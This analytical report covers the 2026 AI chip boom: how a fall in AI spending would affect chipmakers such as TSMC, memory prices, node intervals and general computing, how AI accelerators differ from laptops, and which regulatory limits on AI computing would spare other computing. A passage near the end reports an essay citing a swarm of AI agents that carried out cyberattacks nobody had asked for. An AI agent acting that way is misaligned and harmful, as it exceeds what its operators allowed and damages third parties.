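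The 2023 memory slump is the clearest case of a fall in demand delaying a new chip manufacturing process. In December 2022 Micron slowed the rollout of its newest DRAM and pushed the next generation, 1-gamma, back to 2025. Each new DRAM process increases the number of bits a manufacturer can produce, so Micron delayed to avoid adding to the oversupply. TSMC has less reason to delay a new process, because its customers pay more for better transistors even when they buy fewer chips.

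These cases may make a future crash look milder than it would be. In 2001 more than 20 companies could make chips on the 130-nanometer process, then the newest, so one that fell behind risked losing its customers to another. Today only TSMC, Samsung and Intel compete at the leading edge, and TSMC is far ahead in sales, so it could delay a node by a year with less risk of losing customers. Also, none of the earlier crashes removed a group of buyers that accounted for most of the expected growth in leading-edge revenue.

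### AI shares fell in late 2026, but orders held up

Chip shares fell more than 10% in both October and November 2026, the first two consecutive monthly falls of that size since 2008 (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). On November 5, the PHLX index of large chip companies fell as much as 11.2%. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would slow data-center construction (The Korea Times, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data-center capacity that the US is expected to add in 2028.

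Investors had already begun to doubt whether AI companies could keep paying for their expansion. US interest rates had risen in late summer, making it harder for neoclouds (smaller companies that rent out AI computing) to borrow. Shares in two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, fell by half or more in the month after October 6. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record high.

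In late October, Amazon reported a plunge in free cash flow, the money left after investment (Lang and Uberti, 2026, *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*). Intel's shares fell 29% in a day after it forecast a long slowdown in PC sales. Intel blamed the slowdown on memory prices, which AI demand had raised, so part of the autumn's fall in chip shares came from too much AI demand for memory rather than too little.

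Share prices are also a noisy guide to orders. Chip shares soared in late November when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, then lost most of the gain the next day (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw*). After a drop on December 2, the PHLX semiconductor index was still up 35.9% for the year (EconoTimes, 2026, *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop*). It fell another 6.4% on December 4 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*).

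Industry figures from October 2026 showed no collapse. TSMC forecast fourth-quarter revenue 58% higher than a year earlier, left its capital budget unchanged, and said it had nearly 20 factories under construction. South Korea exported $56.4 billion of chips that month, nearly 260% more than in October 2025 and almost half of its total exports (The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026)).

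But revenue and exports respond slowly. If a cloud company cut its orders in October, TSMC's wafer sales might not fall until early 2027. Nvidia raised its supply commitments during the sell-off, which is better evidence about future demand, although Nvidia could be wrong. TSMC was somewhat more cautious. It still called demand for its advanced processes extremely strong, but said it was planning prudently for 2027 because of component prices and the uncertain economy.

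### Debt, cash and a few large buyers

Cloud companies used to pay for most of their data centers from profits, but they now borrow more. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026), who heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), writes that the largest cloud companies' share of new investment-grade corporate bonds rose from less than 1% to 10% in two years. She also warns about circular deals, in which a cloud company invests in an AI laboratory that then rents computing from it. If the laboratory disappoints investors, the cloud company loses both a customer and part of its investment.

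Chip suppliers finance their customers too. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave could not sell through April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Such a promise helps a neocloud borrow to buy more accelerators. In a crash, Nvidia would have to pay for idle computing capacity while its own sales were falling, much as Lucent lost money on loans to its customers.

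The biggest cloud companies are financially much stronger than the telecom companies of 2001. Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at the rating agency Moody's, said in October that the cloud companies had entered this period with ample cash (凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026)). Widespread defaults among them are therefore unlikely, but they could still stop buying accelerators as soon as their managers decide that the chips are unprofitable. A neocloud with loans to repay, by contrast, might keep renting out its existing chips at low prices.

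Large reserves might let cloud companies stop more abruptly, since they could afford to pay penalties and leave buildings unfinished. A few of them buy or pay for most accelerators, so one decision to cut spending could affect Nvidia, TSMC and SK Hynix together. Smaller cuts might spread more slowly. In November Microsoft was tightening its oversight of data-center projects by Nebius and other neoclouds, according to the same Korea Times report.

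Government aid would do little to replace the lost orders. The US awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants for its Arizona factories, about a tenth of TSMC's capital budget for 2026. A US tax credit covers 35% of qualifying spending on chip factories, but it shrinks when companies build less. Aid can also fail to save a weak company. Japan's state-owned development bank invested ¥30 billion in the memory maker Elpida in 2009, and Elpida filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

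### Estimates of the wider damage

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, includes a scenario in which AI fails to raise productivity as expected. In that scenario, US shares fall 20% and borrowing becomes harder. By 2028 world output is 1.1% lower than in the IMF's main forecast, with losses of 1.8% in the US and 1.7% in Asia (葛, 2026, *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管*). The IMF stressed that the scenario was not a prediction.

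A milder scenario from October 2025, which included a moderate fall in AI shares, reduced global growth by 0.4% (IMF, *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom*, 2026). The research firm Oxford Economics modeled a technology slump that left US output 2% below its baseline in 2028 (冯, *AI“金丝雀”拉响警报*, 2026).

These estimates cover whole economies and don't give a figure for chip investment, but they suggest an AI crash would reduce demand for other chips too. Households that lost money on shares would delay buying phones and PCs, and companies would postpone replacing servers. TSMC might then struggle to sell the wafers that AI chip designers no longer wanted, even at lower prices.

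The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, has made the estimate that deals most directly with the chip industry. In July 2026 it dismissed fears that the boom had peaked and pointed to slow growth in supply (The Korea Times' *BOK sees AI-driven chip supercycle continuing, dismisses 'peak-out' concerns* (2026)). By October it was also modeling a cut in spending by US technology companies. 冯 reports that in this scenario chip prices fall 10%, Korean chip exports fall $50 billion to $100 billion short of forecast in 2027, and economic growth is about 0.4 percentage points lower.

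A 10% price fall would be mild by memory industry standards. At October's rate, Korea would earn about $677 billion a year from chip exports, so a 10% fall would cost it $68 billion, which is within the bank's range. If prices halved, as they easily could after a fivefold rise, Korea would lose about $340 billion.

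## Whether slower AI growth would slow general computing

If AI spending slowed gradually and with warning, phones, PCs and ordinary servers would probably get cheaper within a few years, while the best chips would improve somewhat more slowly in the 2030s. A crash would leave chipmakers with half-finished fabs and parts they couldn't sell. With a year or two of notice, TSMC could instead skip building the next fab and keep its engineers working on the next node.

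### The best chip and the price of an ordinary one

Progress in general computing can mean that the best available chip improves, or that a given capability, such as a PC with 32 gigabytes of memory, gets cheaper. *Progress of computing* (2023), a University of Cambridge working paper, follows the economist William Nordhaus in measuring progress by the cost of computation, since users value the computation rather than the hardware that performs it.

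In 2026, phone makers began switching to N2, TSMC's most advanced process so far, but a 32-gigabyte memory kit cost about three times as much as a year earlier.

The funding effect mainly improves the best chips, because AI money helps pay for better processes. New nodes also used to make a given capability much cheaper, because each fitted far more transistors on a wafer, but this effect has weakened. TSMC expects A14 to fit close to 20% more circuitry than N2 into the same area. If an A14 wafer costs over 20% more than an N2 wafer, each transistor will cost more. A delay to A14 would therefore matter more to buyers who want speed or battery life than to those who want a cheap device.

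The crowding-out effect acts mainly on prices, and much faster. Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI will use just under 60% of N3 wafers in 2026. If AI buyers gave up a tenth of their wafers, the supply for everyone else could rise by about 15%. Crowding out can also delay the best chips in other products. Chiam and colleagues expect some companies that can't get enough N3 wafers to sell their existing designs for longer.

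### A model of the wait between nodes

A simple model gives a rough upper limit on the funding effect. If a node costs F, leading-edge chips bring in revenue of R a year, and the industry reinvests a fraction m of that revenue, the interval between nodes is F/(mR) years.

TSMC spends about a third of its revenue on capital expenditure and about 6% on research and development, so m is roughly 0.4. If a node costs $120 billion and leading-edge revenue is $100 billion a year, the industry invests $40 billion a year and reaches a new node every three years.

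If the industry loses a share s of its revenue, the interval grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). A three-year interval would become 3.75 years if the industry lost a fifth of its revenue, 4.5 years if it lost a third, and six years if it lost half.

TSMC's history gives a reason to doubt that money and timing are so closely linked.

| Node | Start of volume production | Years since previous node | TSMC revenue that year ($ billion) |
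|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 2018 | | 34 |
| N5 | 2020 | 2 | 46 |
| N3 | Late 2022 | 2.5 | 76 |
| N2 | Late 2025 | 3 | 122 |
| A14 | 2028 (planned) | About 3 | |

TSMC's revenue more than tripled between 2018 and 2025, yet the interval between nodes grew from two years to three. For the formula to fit, the cost of a node would need to have risen more than fivefold. Nodes have become more expensive, but TSMC spent much of the extra money on making more wafers at each node. Development also takes time that more spending can't shorten.

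### Research costs much less than capacity

TSMC invested $197 billion over the five years to 2025, only $30 billion of it in research. With half as much to invest, the company could have kept its whole research budget and still had $68.5 billion for fabs and equipment, about 41% of what it actually spent on them.

TSMC made a similar choice on a smaller scale in 2023. Its revenue fell by about 9% and it cut capital expenditure by about 16%, but it raised research spending from roughly $5.5 billion to $5.9 billion. This suggests that TSMC treats research as the last thing to cut, though one mild year doesn't prove that it would do the same in a long slowdown.

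A foundry with fewer orders also needs fewer fabs. Suppose the $120 billion node consists of $18 billion for research, $22 billion for a first fab, and $80 billion for capacity added as orders grow. Research's 15% share of this total matches its share of TSMC's five-year spending. The cost of the first fab is about a third of the $65 billion that TSMC planned in 2024 to spend on its first three Arizona fabs.

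If revenue halves, the foundry needs only $40 billion of added capacity, so the node costs $80 billion. By investing $20 billion a year, it reaches the next node in four years instead of six. It could keep to three years if it paid for the research and the first fab before anything else, but customers would wait longer for large volumes.

The research budget might still shrink, and economists disagree about how much that would matter. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, puts the returns to scale in hardware research at 0.14, meaning that the pace of improvement depends on research spending raised to the power of 0.14. Halving the budget would therefore slow progress by only about 9%. The evidence for this number is weak. It is an estimate of 0.4 for research on Stockfish, a chess program, multiplied by 0.35 to allow for the weak link between money and the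 amount of research labor it buys. At the top of the model's range, where the exponent is 1, halving research spending halves the pace.

Companies also differ a lot in how much they achieve with their research budgets. *GATE* lists 2022 research spending of $17.5 billion at Intel and $5.5 billion at TSMC, yet TSMC was ahead in manufacturing. This comparison overstates TSMC's efficiency, because Intel's figure includes the cost of designing its own processors.

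### Reasons to expect a small effect

TSMC began work on its current and next nodes before AI brought in much of its revenue. Wei estimates that a node takes five to seven years to go from development to high-volume production, which would mean that work on N2 began around 2018 to 2020 and work on A14 around 2021 to 2023. AI accelerators brought in only about 6% of TSMC's revenue in 2023.

Phone sales have paid for new nodes before. Kundojjala and colleagues credit Apple with driving $60 billion to $80 billion of TSMC's investment in leading-edge capacity between 2014 and 2020. Most AI designers still adopt a node later than phone makers do, so a slowdown in AI would reduce a node's early production less than its later production.

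TSMC would still be a very large company without AI. Its 2025 revenue excluding accelerators was about $100 billion, more than its total revenue in 2024. Removing the entire HPC platform is an extreme test, because it also removes PC chips and ordinary server processors. At the rate 张 reports for the third quarter of 2026, the remaining revenue would be about $60 billion a year, slightly more than TSMC's revenue in 2021, when it was developing both N3 and N2.

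### Reasons to expect a larger one

The same $60 billion would buy less progress today, because each node costs more than the last. Apple's $60 billion to $80 billion helped launch three generations, while TSMC now plans to spend about that much in a single year.

Other markets are not growing fast enough to cover the difference. In January 2026 TSMC expected "very minimal" growth in unit sales of phones and PCs, and phone sales have since fallen steeply. Chiam and colleagues describe both markets as saturated, with little room to sell more devices or put more silicon in each one. If each node cost 30% more than the last while revenue stayed flat, the simple model's three-year interval would lengthen to 3.9 years at the next node and 5.1 at the one after, even if the industry lost no customers.

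TSMC also depends on other companies' research. According to *GATE*, ASML spent $3.4 billion on research in 2022, more than 60% of what TSMC spent. The machines TSMC will need in the 2030s depend on that work. Toolmakers are now expanding to meet AI-driven demand. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had announced the day before that it would expand its 2028 capacity to make EUV lithography machines. If chipmakers then needed fewer machines, ASML would have a larger factory to maintain and less revenue to spend on its next design.

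### Each doubling takes more research

Even a freeze in research spending would slow progress, because each improvement takes more work than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this for Moore's law, the long-run pattern of transistor counts on a chip doubling about every two years. They calculated how many researchers the money could have hired by dividing total research spending at more than two dozen chipmakers and equipment companies by the wage of highly skilled workers.

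Between 1971 and 2014, the number of researchers rose 18-fold while transistor counts kept growing at about 35% a year, so research productivity, or progress per researcher, fell by an average of 6.8% a year. Bloom and colleagues still found that it fell by a factor of eight, or nearly 5% a year, when they used their most conservative measure of spending.

If those trends continued and the industry stopped increasing its research, ten years of work would produce between seven and eight years of progress at the old pace. The industry would lose less than a year of progress in the first five years.

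Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the paper's baseline. Chips went through about 25 doublings after the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added far more transistors than the first and, unsurprisingly, took many more researchers. Calling this a decline in productivity assumes that steady exponential growth is normal. The objection is reasonable, but buyers who want the same percentage improvement at the same intervals still need the industry to keep increasing its research.

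However, research spending could keep growing even if AI revenue did not. TSMC spent about $8 billion on research in 2025. If that grew by 6.8% a year for ten years, on top of wage growth of 3% a year, it would reach about $21 billion. That is 12% of TSMC's expected 2026 revenue, twice the present share but affordable for a company with an operating margin of almost 60%. A company whose margin had fallen sharply would find it much harder to afford.

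### Three paths for AI spending

The table applies the interval model to three gradual slowdowns. It assumes that AI and general computing each supply half of leading-edge revenue today, that revenue from general computing grows 5% a year, and that the cost of a node rises 7% a year, roughly in line with the growth in research effort that Bloom and colleagues measured. The higher figure in each range comes from the simple formula, and the lower one assumes that a foundry builds less capacity when it has fewer orders. With faster growth, the simple formula gives the lower figure, because more orders require more fabs.

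| AI revenue | Interval after five years | Interval after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 10% a year | 2.9 to 3.0 years | 2.8 to 2.9 years |
| Stays at today's level | 3.2 to 3.7 years | 3.5 to 4.5 years |
| Falls 90%, to about its 2023 level | 4.0 to 6.1 years | 4.3 to 6.8 years |

Slower growth would do little to either measure of progress at first. TSMC's fabs ran at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). In March, Chiam and colleagues expected that TSMC would be unable to meet all demand for another two years because it lacked cleanroom space. AI buyers could scale back their plans and still want more wafers than they were getting, so they would keep taking every spare one. Over five to ten years, AI revenue growing at 10% a year would still outpace the assumed rise in costs, so the model gives no delay.

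A freeze would help other buyers much more within two years, because new fabs would open and AI buyers wouldn't take their output. If N3 capacity grew by 15% in a year while AI purchases stayed the same, supply for other buyers could grow by more than a third. Those buyers probably wouldn't want that much, so TSMC would postpone some of the fabs it plans to open in 2028. Memory prices would ease too, though more slowly if memory makers cut back their expansion.

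The harm from a freeze would come later. By October 2026 TSMC had begun preparing capacity for A14, so that node would probably arrive on time. If every node brings the gains TSMC expects from A14, then under the intervals in the table, the best chips after ten years would be 2 to 9% slower at the same power than they would have been without a freeze, or would need 7 to 24% more power to match that speed. A household would barely notice the difference in speed, and would probably gain more from several years of cheaper memory. The owner of a large server fleet or a supercomputer, who pays for electricity every hour, might lose more than they saved on hardware.

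The estimate for a freeze depends heavily on growth in other markets. If revenue from general computing also stayed flat, the interval after ten years would be four to six years.

A return to 2023 levels would free more than half of N3's output and most of the wafers now used for HBM. Even if the decline took two years, other buyers couldn't absorb that much, and prices would fall well below those of 2026. But this path would also damage later nodes the most. On the same assumptions, the best chips after ten years would be roughly 10 to 25% slower, or need 30 to 80% more power for the same speed.

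The benefit to prices would fade on all three paths. Factories now under construction should ease the shortages around the end of the decade even if AI keeps growing, so a slowdown would mainly bring other buyers relief sooner. Chipmakers would also stop adding capacity once prices fell. But losses in process technology would grow over time, because a late node delays the ones that follow it.

Slower growth or a freeze would therefore probably help general computing more than hurt it for at least five years. A return to 2023 levels would give buyers cheap chips for several years, but by the mid-2030s the chips available would probably be noticeably worse than if AI spending had continued.

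### Evidence that would narrow the range

The most useful missing number is the smallest volume of orders that would justify a new node. TSMC publishes its total research spending but not how much goes to each node, or how many wafers it must sell before a node pays for itself. If phone makers' orders alone exceeded that minimum, losing AI customers would affect how many fabs TSMC built but not when the next node arrived. If those orders fell short, the higher figures in the table would be more accurate.

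TSMC's A14 process, due in 2028, will partly test whether new nodes depend on AI demand. If Apple takes about two-thirds of the node's wafers, as Kundojjala and colleagues forecast, a phone company can still buy enough to support a new node through its first years. If AI companies take most of the early wafers instead, a later slowdown in AI would remove the customers that pay for early improvements in manufacturing.

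Wafer prices are private, so outsiders can't tell whether AI orders help cover fixed costs and so lower the prices other buyers, such as phone makers, pay, or make wafers scarce and so raise them. Comparing contract prices for the same node before and after AI designers adopted it, adjusted for TSMC's rising costs, would help show which effect is larger.

Toolmakers' research budgets in a weak year would be more informative than TSMC's in a strong one. If ASML and its competitors kept spending on the development of new machines while their sales fell, the whole supply chain could maintain development through a downturn, as TSMC did in 2023. If they cut research as sales fell, TSMC might have to wait for new tools even if it kept all its engineers.

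## Whether AI hardware and ordinary computers are becoming the same thing

A limit on AI computing can exempt phones and PCs only if regulators can tell them apart from AI hardware. That has become harder because many new PCs have circuits designed for AI, and AI companies buy large numbers of ordinary server processors. But the biggest AI machines are still very different from anything in a home. One current accelerator can read its memory about 70 times as fast as a top AI laptop can.

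### What a neural processing unit does

A neural processing unit (NPU) is a part of a processor that runs neural networks using little power. A neural network consists mainly of numbers called weights. To run the network, a computer multiplies the weights by the network's inputs and adds up the results, billions of times. A CPU can do this, but it uses much of its energy fetching and scheduling instructions. An NPU has thousands of small circuits that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total.

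The circuits can be small because they work at low precision. Many NPUs use 8-bit whole numbers, which run from −128 to 127. If each step represents 0.01, the NPU stores a weight of 0.374 as 37 and treats it as 0.37. Most networks tolerate such rounding errors well. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so an 8-bit multiplier takes up about a sixteenth of the area of a 32-bit one.

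Manufacturers rate NPUs in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. An NPU with 16,000 circuits that each do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, at 1.25 billion cycles per second, provides 40 TOPS if the multiplication and addition count as separate operations. Microsoft requires an NPU of that speed for its Copilot+ PCs, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's RTX Spark is an AI "superchip" that will power Windows laptops*.

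Every iPhone model Apple has launched since late 2017 has an NPU, and so do most expensive Android phones. PCs are catching up. Gartner (2024), which counts any PC with an NPU as an AI PC, forecast that AI PCs would make up 43% of PC shipments in 2025. Gartner (2025) cut that figure to 31% but expected 55%, or 143 million PCs, in 2026. Counterpoint Research forecast about 59% for 2026, using its own category of "AI-advanced" PCs. Gartner's forecast of 143 million is probably too high because it was made before memory prices hurt PC sales.

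These shares are a poor measure of how much people want AI on their PCs, because chipmakers now build NPUs into many of their standard processors. NPU speed is also a poor guide to how well a PC can run AI. The research firm IDC puts PCs with NPUs below 40 TOPS in its lowest class of AI PC, according to TweakTown's *AI PCs expected to be close to 60% of total PC shipments*. That class would include PCs with Apple's M4 Max, which has a 38 TOPS NPU, even though the chip's graphics processor can also run AI models and its memory is very fast for a laptop.

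### A laptop and an accelerator compared

In 2026 Nvidia announced RTX Spark, a chip for Windows laptops and small desktops. The table compares the best laptop version with one Rubin accelerator, using peak figures from Nvidia, Tom's Hardware (2026) and Thunder Compute's *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (2026). A petaflop is a million billion operations per second.

| | RTX Spark laptop | Rubin accelerator | Ratio |
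|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic | 1 petaflop | 50 petaflops | 50 |
| Memory size | 128 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes | 2.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 300 gigabytes per second | 22,000 gigabytes per second | 73 |
| Links to other chips | About 126 gigabytes per second | 3,600 gigabytes per second | 29 |
| Power | 45 to 80 watts | About 2,500 watts | 31 to 56 |

The laptop's link speed assumes 16 lanes of PCI Express 5, the standard connection for graphics cards, and a laptop with fewer lanes would be further behind. Rubin's power figure comes from Nvidia's specifications for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, so it includes each accelerator's share of the power used by CPUs and other equipment.

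The arithmetic figures are best cases. According to The Decoder, the laptop's petaflop depends on sparsity, a method of skipping weights that equal zero. Sparsity normally doubles an Nvidia chip's rating, so the laptop would reach about half a petaflop without it. CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* gives Rubin 35 petaflops without sparsity, which raises the ratio of Rubin's speed to the laptop's to about 70. It also warns that the first Rubin chips may fall short of the planned memory bandwidth.

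Most AI PCs are much weaker than RTX Spark. Rubin can reach 17.5 petaflops at 8-bit precision, about 440 times the rate of a 40-TOPS NPU.

### Why memory bandwidth limits AI on a laptop

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read every weight it uses from memory, because the weights don't fit in its caches. The maximum speed for one user is therefore the memory bandwidth divided by the bytes of weights read per token.

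Nvidia says RTX Spark can run models with 120 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 60 gigabytes. If the model uses all of them for every token, the laptop, which can read 300 gigabytes a second from memory, can generate at most 5 tokens a second, while Rubin can generate about 367.

Faster arithmetic would not make the laptop generate tokens faster. Each weight needs about two operations per token, or 240 billion operations per token for the whole model, so half a petaflop could produce about 2,000 tokens a second. At five tokens a second, the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. Apple's M4 Max, with 546 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, could reach about nine tokens a second despite its much lower TOPS rating.

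Model designers can reduce how much data the chip reads. Many large models use a "mixture of experts", which activates only some of the parameters for each token. If a model uses 5 billion of its 120 billion parameters per token, the chip reads 2.5 gigabytes per token and the laptop's limit rises to 120 tokens a second. A phone with a bandwidth of 80 gigabytes per second could generate about 53 tokens a second from a 3-billion-parameter model, but it would have far too little memory for the 120-billion-parameter model.

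Another advantage of data centers is that they serve many people at once. An accelerator can read the weights once and use them to produce a token for each of 100 users. In the ideal case, Rubin would then generate 36,700 tokens a second from the full 120-billion-parameter model, using about 0.07 joules per token, compared with up to 16 joules on the laptop. The real gap is smaller because the accelerator must also read each user's stored intermediate results, but large models will still take much less energy to run on shared machines.

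### AI agents need ordinary processors

Between calls to a language model, an AI agent may search files, open web pages or test a program, and those tasks run on CPUs. TSMC said in July 2026 that agents were reviving the CPU's role in AI data centers, and that CPUs and accelerators use "the same kind of leading-edge technologies". For example, Nvidia's Vera CPU and Rubin GPU both use TSMC's N3 node, according to Chiam and colleagues.

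Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack has 36 CPUs for 72 accelerators. *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026) reports that some systems for autonomous agents need one CPU per accelerator. At that ratio, the rack's accelerators would need twice as many CPUs.

CPU makers' sales have risen sharply. Intel's data-center revenue grew by a record 59% in the second quarter of 2026 (Martin, 2026, *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low*). AMD's server processor sales to both cloud companies and other businesses more than doubled in the third quarter. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, called AI agents "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud" (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). Chinese cloud companies have come under pressure to sign long-term supply commitments (Hsiao, 2026, *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity*).

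Agents don't explain all of this growth. Chiam and colleagues expected companies to begin replacing aging servers in 2026, which would have raised CPU sales anyway. An executive at a company that builds systems with Intel chips told Martin that his business customers were not yet building data centers for autonomous agents, and that he had not seen the shortages Intel described. Intel also had manufacturing problems, including poor yields, a lack of packaging substrates and a fatal explosion at its factory in Israel.

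Still, the demand is large enough that AMD has designed a rack, Helion, that holds up to 144 server CPUs and no accelerators. A cloud company could switch it between running agents and running a bank's database.

### Scientific computing on AI chips

Scientific programs often use 64-bit numbers because rounding errors can build up over billions of steps. AI needs much less precision, and Nvidia has designed its accelerators accordingly. According to specifications reproduced by Wccftech, its Rubin accelerator performs 33 trillion 64-bit operations a second. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, had about the same general 64-bit rate and could multiply 64-bit matrices at twice that rate.

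Nvidia compensates with emulation, in which software breaks each long number into short pieces that the low-precision circuits can handle. Decimal numbers work the same way. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 on a calculator that accepts only two digits, one can split the numbers into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78:

- 12 × 56 = 672, which stands for 6,720,000
- 12 × 78 = 936, which stands for 93,600
- 34 × 56 = 1,904, which stands for 190,400
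- 34 × 78 = 2,652

The four results add up to 7,006,652, the exact answer. If each 64-bit number is split into eight pieces, one long multiplication becomes 64 short ones. The extra work is worthwhile on Rubin because its 8-bit arithmetic is about 530 times as fast as its 64-bit arithmetic. Emulation raises Rubin's rate for multiplying 64-bit matrices to 200 trillion operations a second, three times the H100's rate.

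Emulation helps programs that spend most of their time multiplying large matrices. Many simulations of weather or fluids do other kinds of arithmetic, on which Rubin is no faster than the H100. But these programs often spend much of their time waiting for data, so they can benefit from the fast memory that AI buyers have paid for. Researchers are also replacing parts of some simulations with neural networks, which makes AI chips a natural choice.

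Scientific computing and AI still have different hardware needs. Nvidia makes a separate Rubin HPC chip, probably because its standard accelerator suits scientists less well.

### What still separates the largest AI systems

AI accelerators differ from ordinary computers in cost, power and cooling. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI developers with a chip similar to RTX Spark, sells for $3,999. At the HBM prices TrendForce forecasts for 2027, the memory alone in a single Rubin accelerator would cost at least $6,900. An accelerator also needs more power than a standard US wall outlet can supply. WWT, a technology services company, describes Nvidia's Rubin systems as fully liquid-cooled.

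Fast links let thousands of accelerators work as one machine. When several machines train a model together, they regularly exchange corrections to its weights. For a model with 120 billion parameters, at two bytes per correction, each exchange contains about 240 gigabytes of data. Rubin's links could send that much in about 0.13 seconds, while a laptop with a 1-gigabit internet connection would take 32 minutes. Developers can compress the data or exchange it less often, but large-scale training on home computers would still be slow and awkward.

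Home computers have a lot of computing power in total. If each of the 143 million AI PCs in Gartner's forecast had a 40-TOPS NPU, together they could do 8-bit arithmetic as fast as about eight of Nvidia's 100-megawatt sites. But they would belong to millions of people and have only slow connections to one another.

Large AI systems belong to far fewer owners. Kovar reports plans for roughly 3 gigawatts of data centers with AMD accelerators in 2027, which would use as much power as 30 sites of 100 megawatts each. Lead customers for AMD's newest AI racks include Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Su said AMD knows which data centers its GPUs go to. Ownership may spread as Dell, HPE and other server makers begin selling these racks, but few organizations can afford hundreds of megawatts of equipment.

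### Which overlaps make AI hardware hard to define

AI chips and ordinary processors already share factories, but this doesn't make AI chips much harder to define in law, because a regulator can classify a finished chip without knowing what else the factory makes. Devices that handle both ordinary computing and AI are not much of a problem yet either, because a laptop that runs a small model can't replace a data center.

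Shared designs make it hard to define AI hardware by a chip's features. A rule covering every chip with low-precision matrix circuits would include more than half of the PCs that Gartner expected in 2026. RTX Spark uses the same CUDA software and 4-bit number format as Nvidia's data-center chips, so neither feature distinguishes it from them. A rule based on a product's intended market would work no better, since it might cover DGX Spark as an AI computer but exempt a Windows PC with nearly the same chip.

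Regulators could avoid most of these problems by setting thresholds for memory bandwidth and links between chips, since even a top AI laptop is far behind a large accelerator on both. The gap in bandwidth should last for some time, because laptops would take more than 23 years to reach Rubin's current level if their bandwidth grew by 20% a year.

Shared workloads are harder to regulate, because a server CPU has the same technical specifications whether it runs an AI agent or a payroll system. A definition that covered all the hardware AI companies use would therefore include most new server processors. Regulators could leave CPUs out and still limit agents considerably, since agents need accelerators to run large models quickly. But a rule limited to large accelerators would also cover scientific supercomputers that use them, so exempting science would depend on who operates the machine and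 what they use it for.

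## Which limits on AI computing would spare general computing

Limits on how companies use AI chips would do the least harm to the investment that AI shares with other computing, but would do little to make memory cheaper. A cap on HBM output could give phone and PC makers more memory within a year or two if memory makers kept building factories. Limits on factories or chipmaking tools would probably hurt general computing before they hurt AI, because AI companies can outbid most other customers for what the remaining factories produce.

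*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for regulating AI through hardware. Only a few companies make the chips, and regulators can detect large clusters, count the chips and deny people access to them. The paper also recommends exempting small-scale AI computing and computing unrelated to AI. That exemption would spare PC owners the paperwork, but it would not protect them if chipmakers lost AI revenue and built fewer factories.

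| Where the limit acts | Examples | AI chip revenue | Other computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of chips | Training thresholds, waiting periods | Changes little if customers' use keeps growing | Keeps the shared investment, but also the shortages |
| Sale or ownership | Registration, licenses, ownership caps | Changes little under registration, falls under a tight cap | Depends on how tight the cap is |
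| AI-specific parts | Quotas for HBM or CoWoS | Grows more slowly or stops growing | Gets more memory soon, but less investment later |
| Factories and tools | Bans on new fabs or lithography machines | Falls slowly | Loses wafers directly |

### Waiting periods and limits on research

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without limiting the number of chips. His two reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. His November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes a law that combines risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing of the most capable models.

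Dario Amodei's proposed speed limit would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve the next one (Parekh, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which could lengthen over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest stage of training, by at least six weeks (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

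These measures should barely affect chip orders, because a company can still use its chips during a waiting period to serve customers, run older models and do safety research. The plan would also let regulators block training and releases, which could affect orders more. Companies order accelerators because they expect to sell access to better models, so they would have a reason to order fewer if the government often blocked those models.

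Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. He wants an immediate pause on AI research, followed by an international deal.

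Other proposals would limit how much computing a company can use to make AI more capable. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing to run models for outside customers. During a temporary pause on improving models, that share could rise to 100%. Auditors would check how the companies used their chips.

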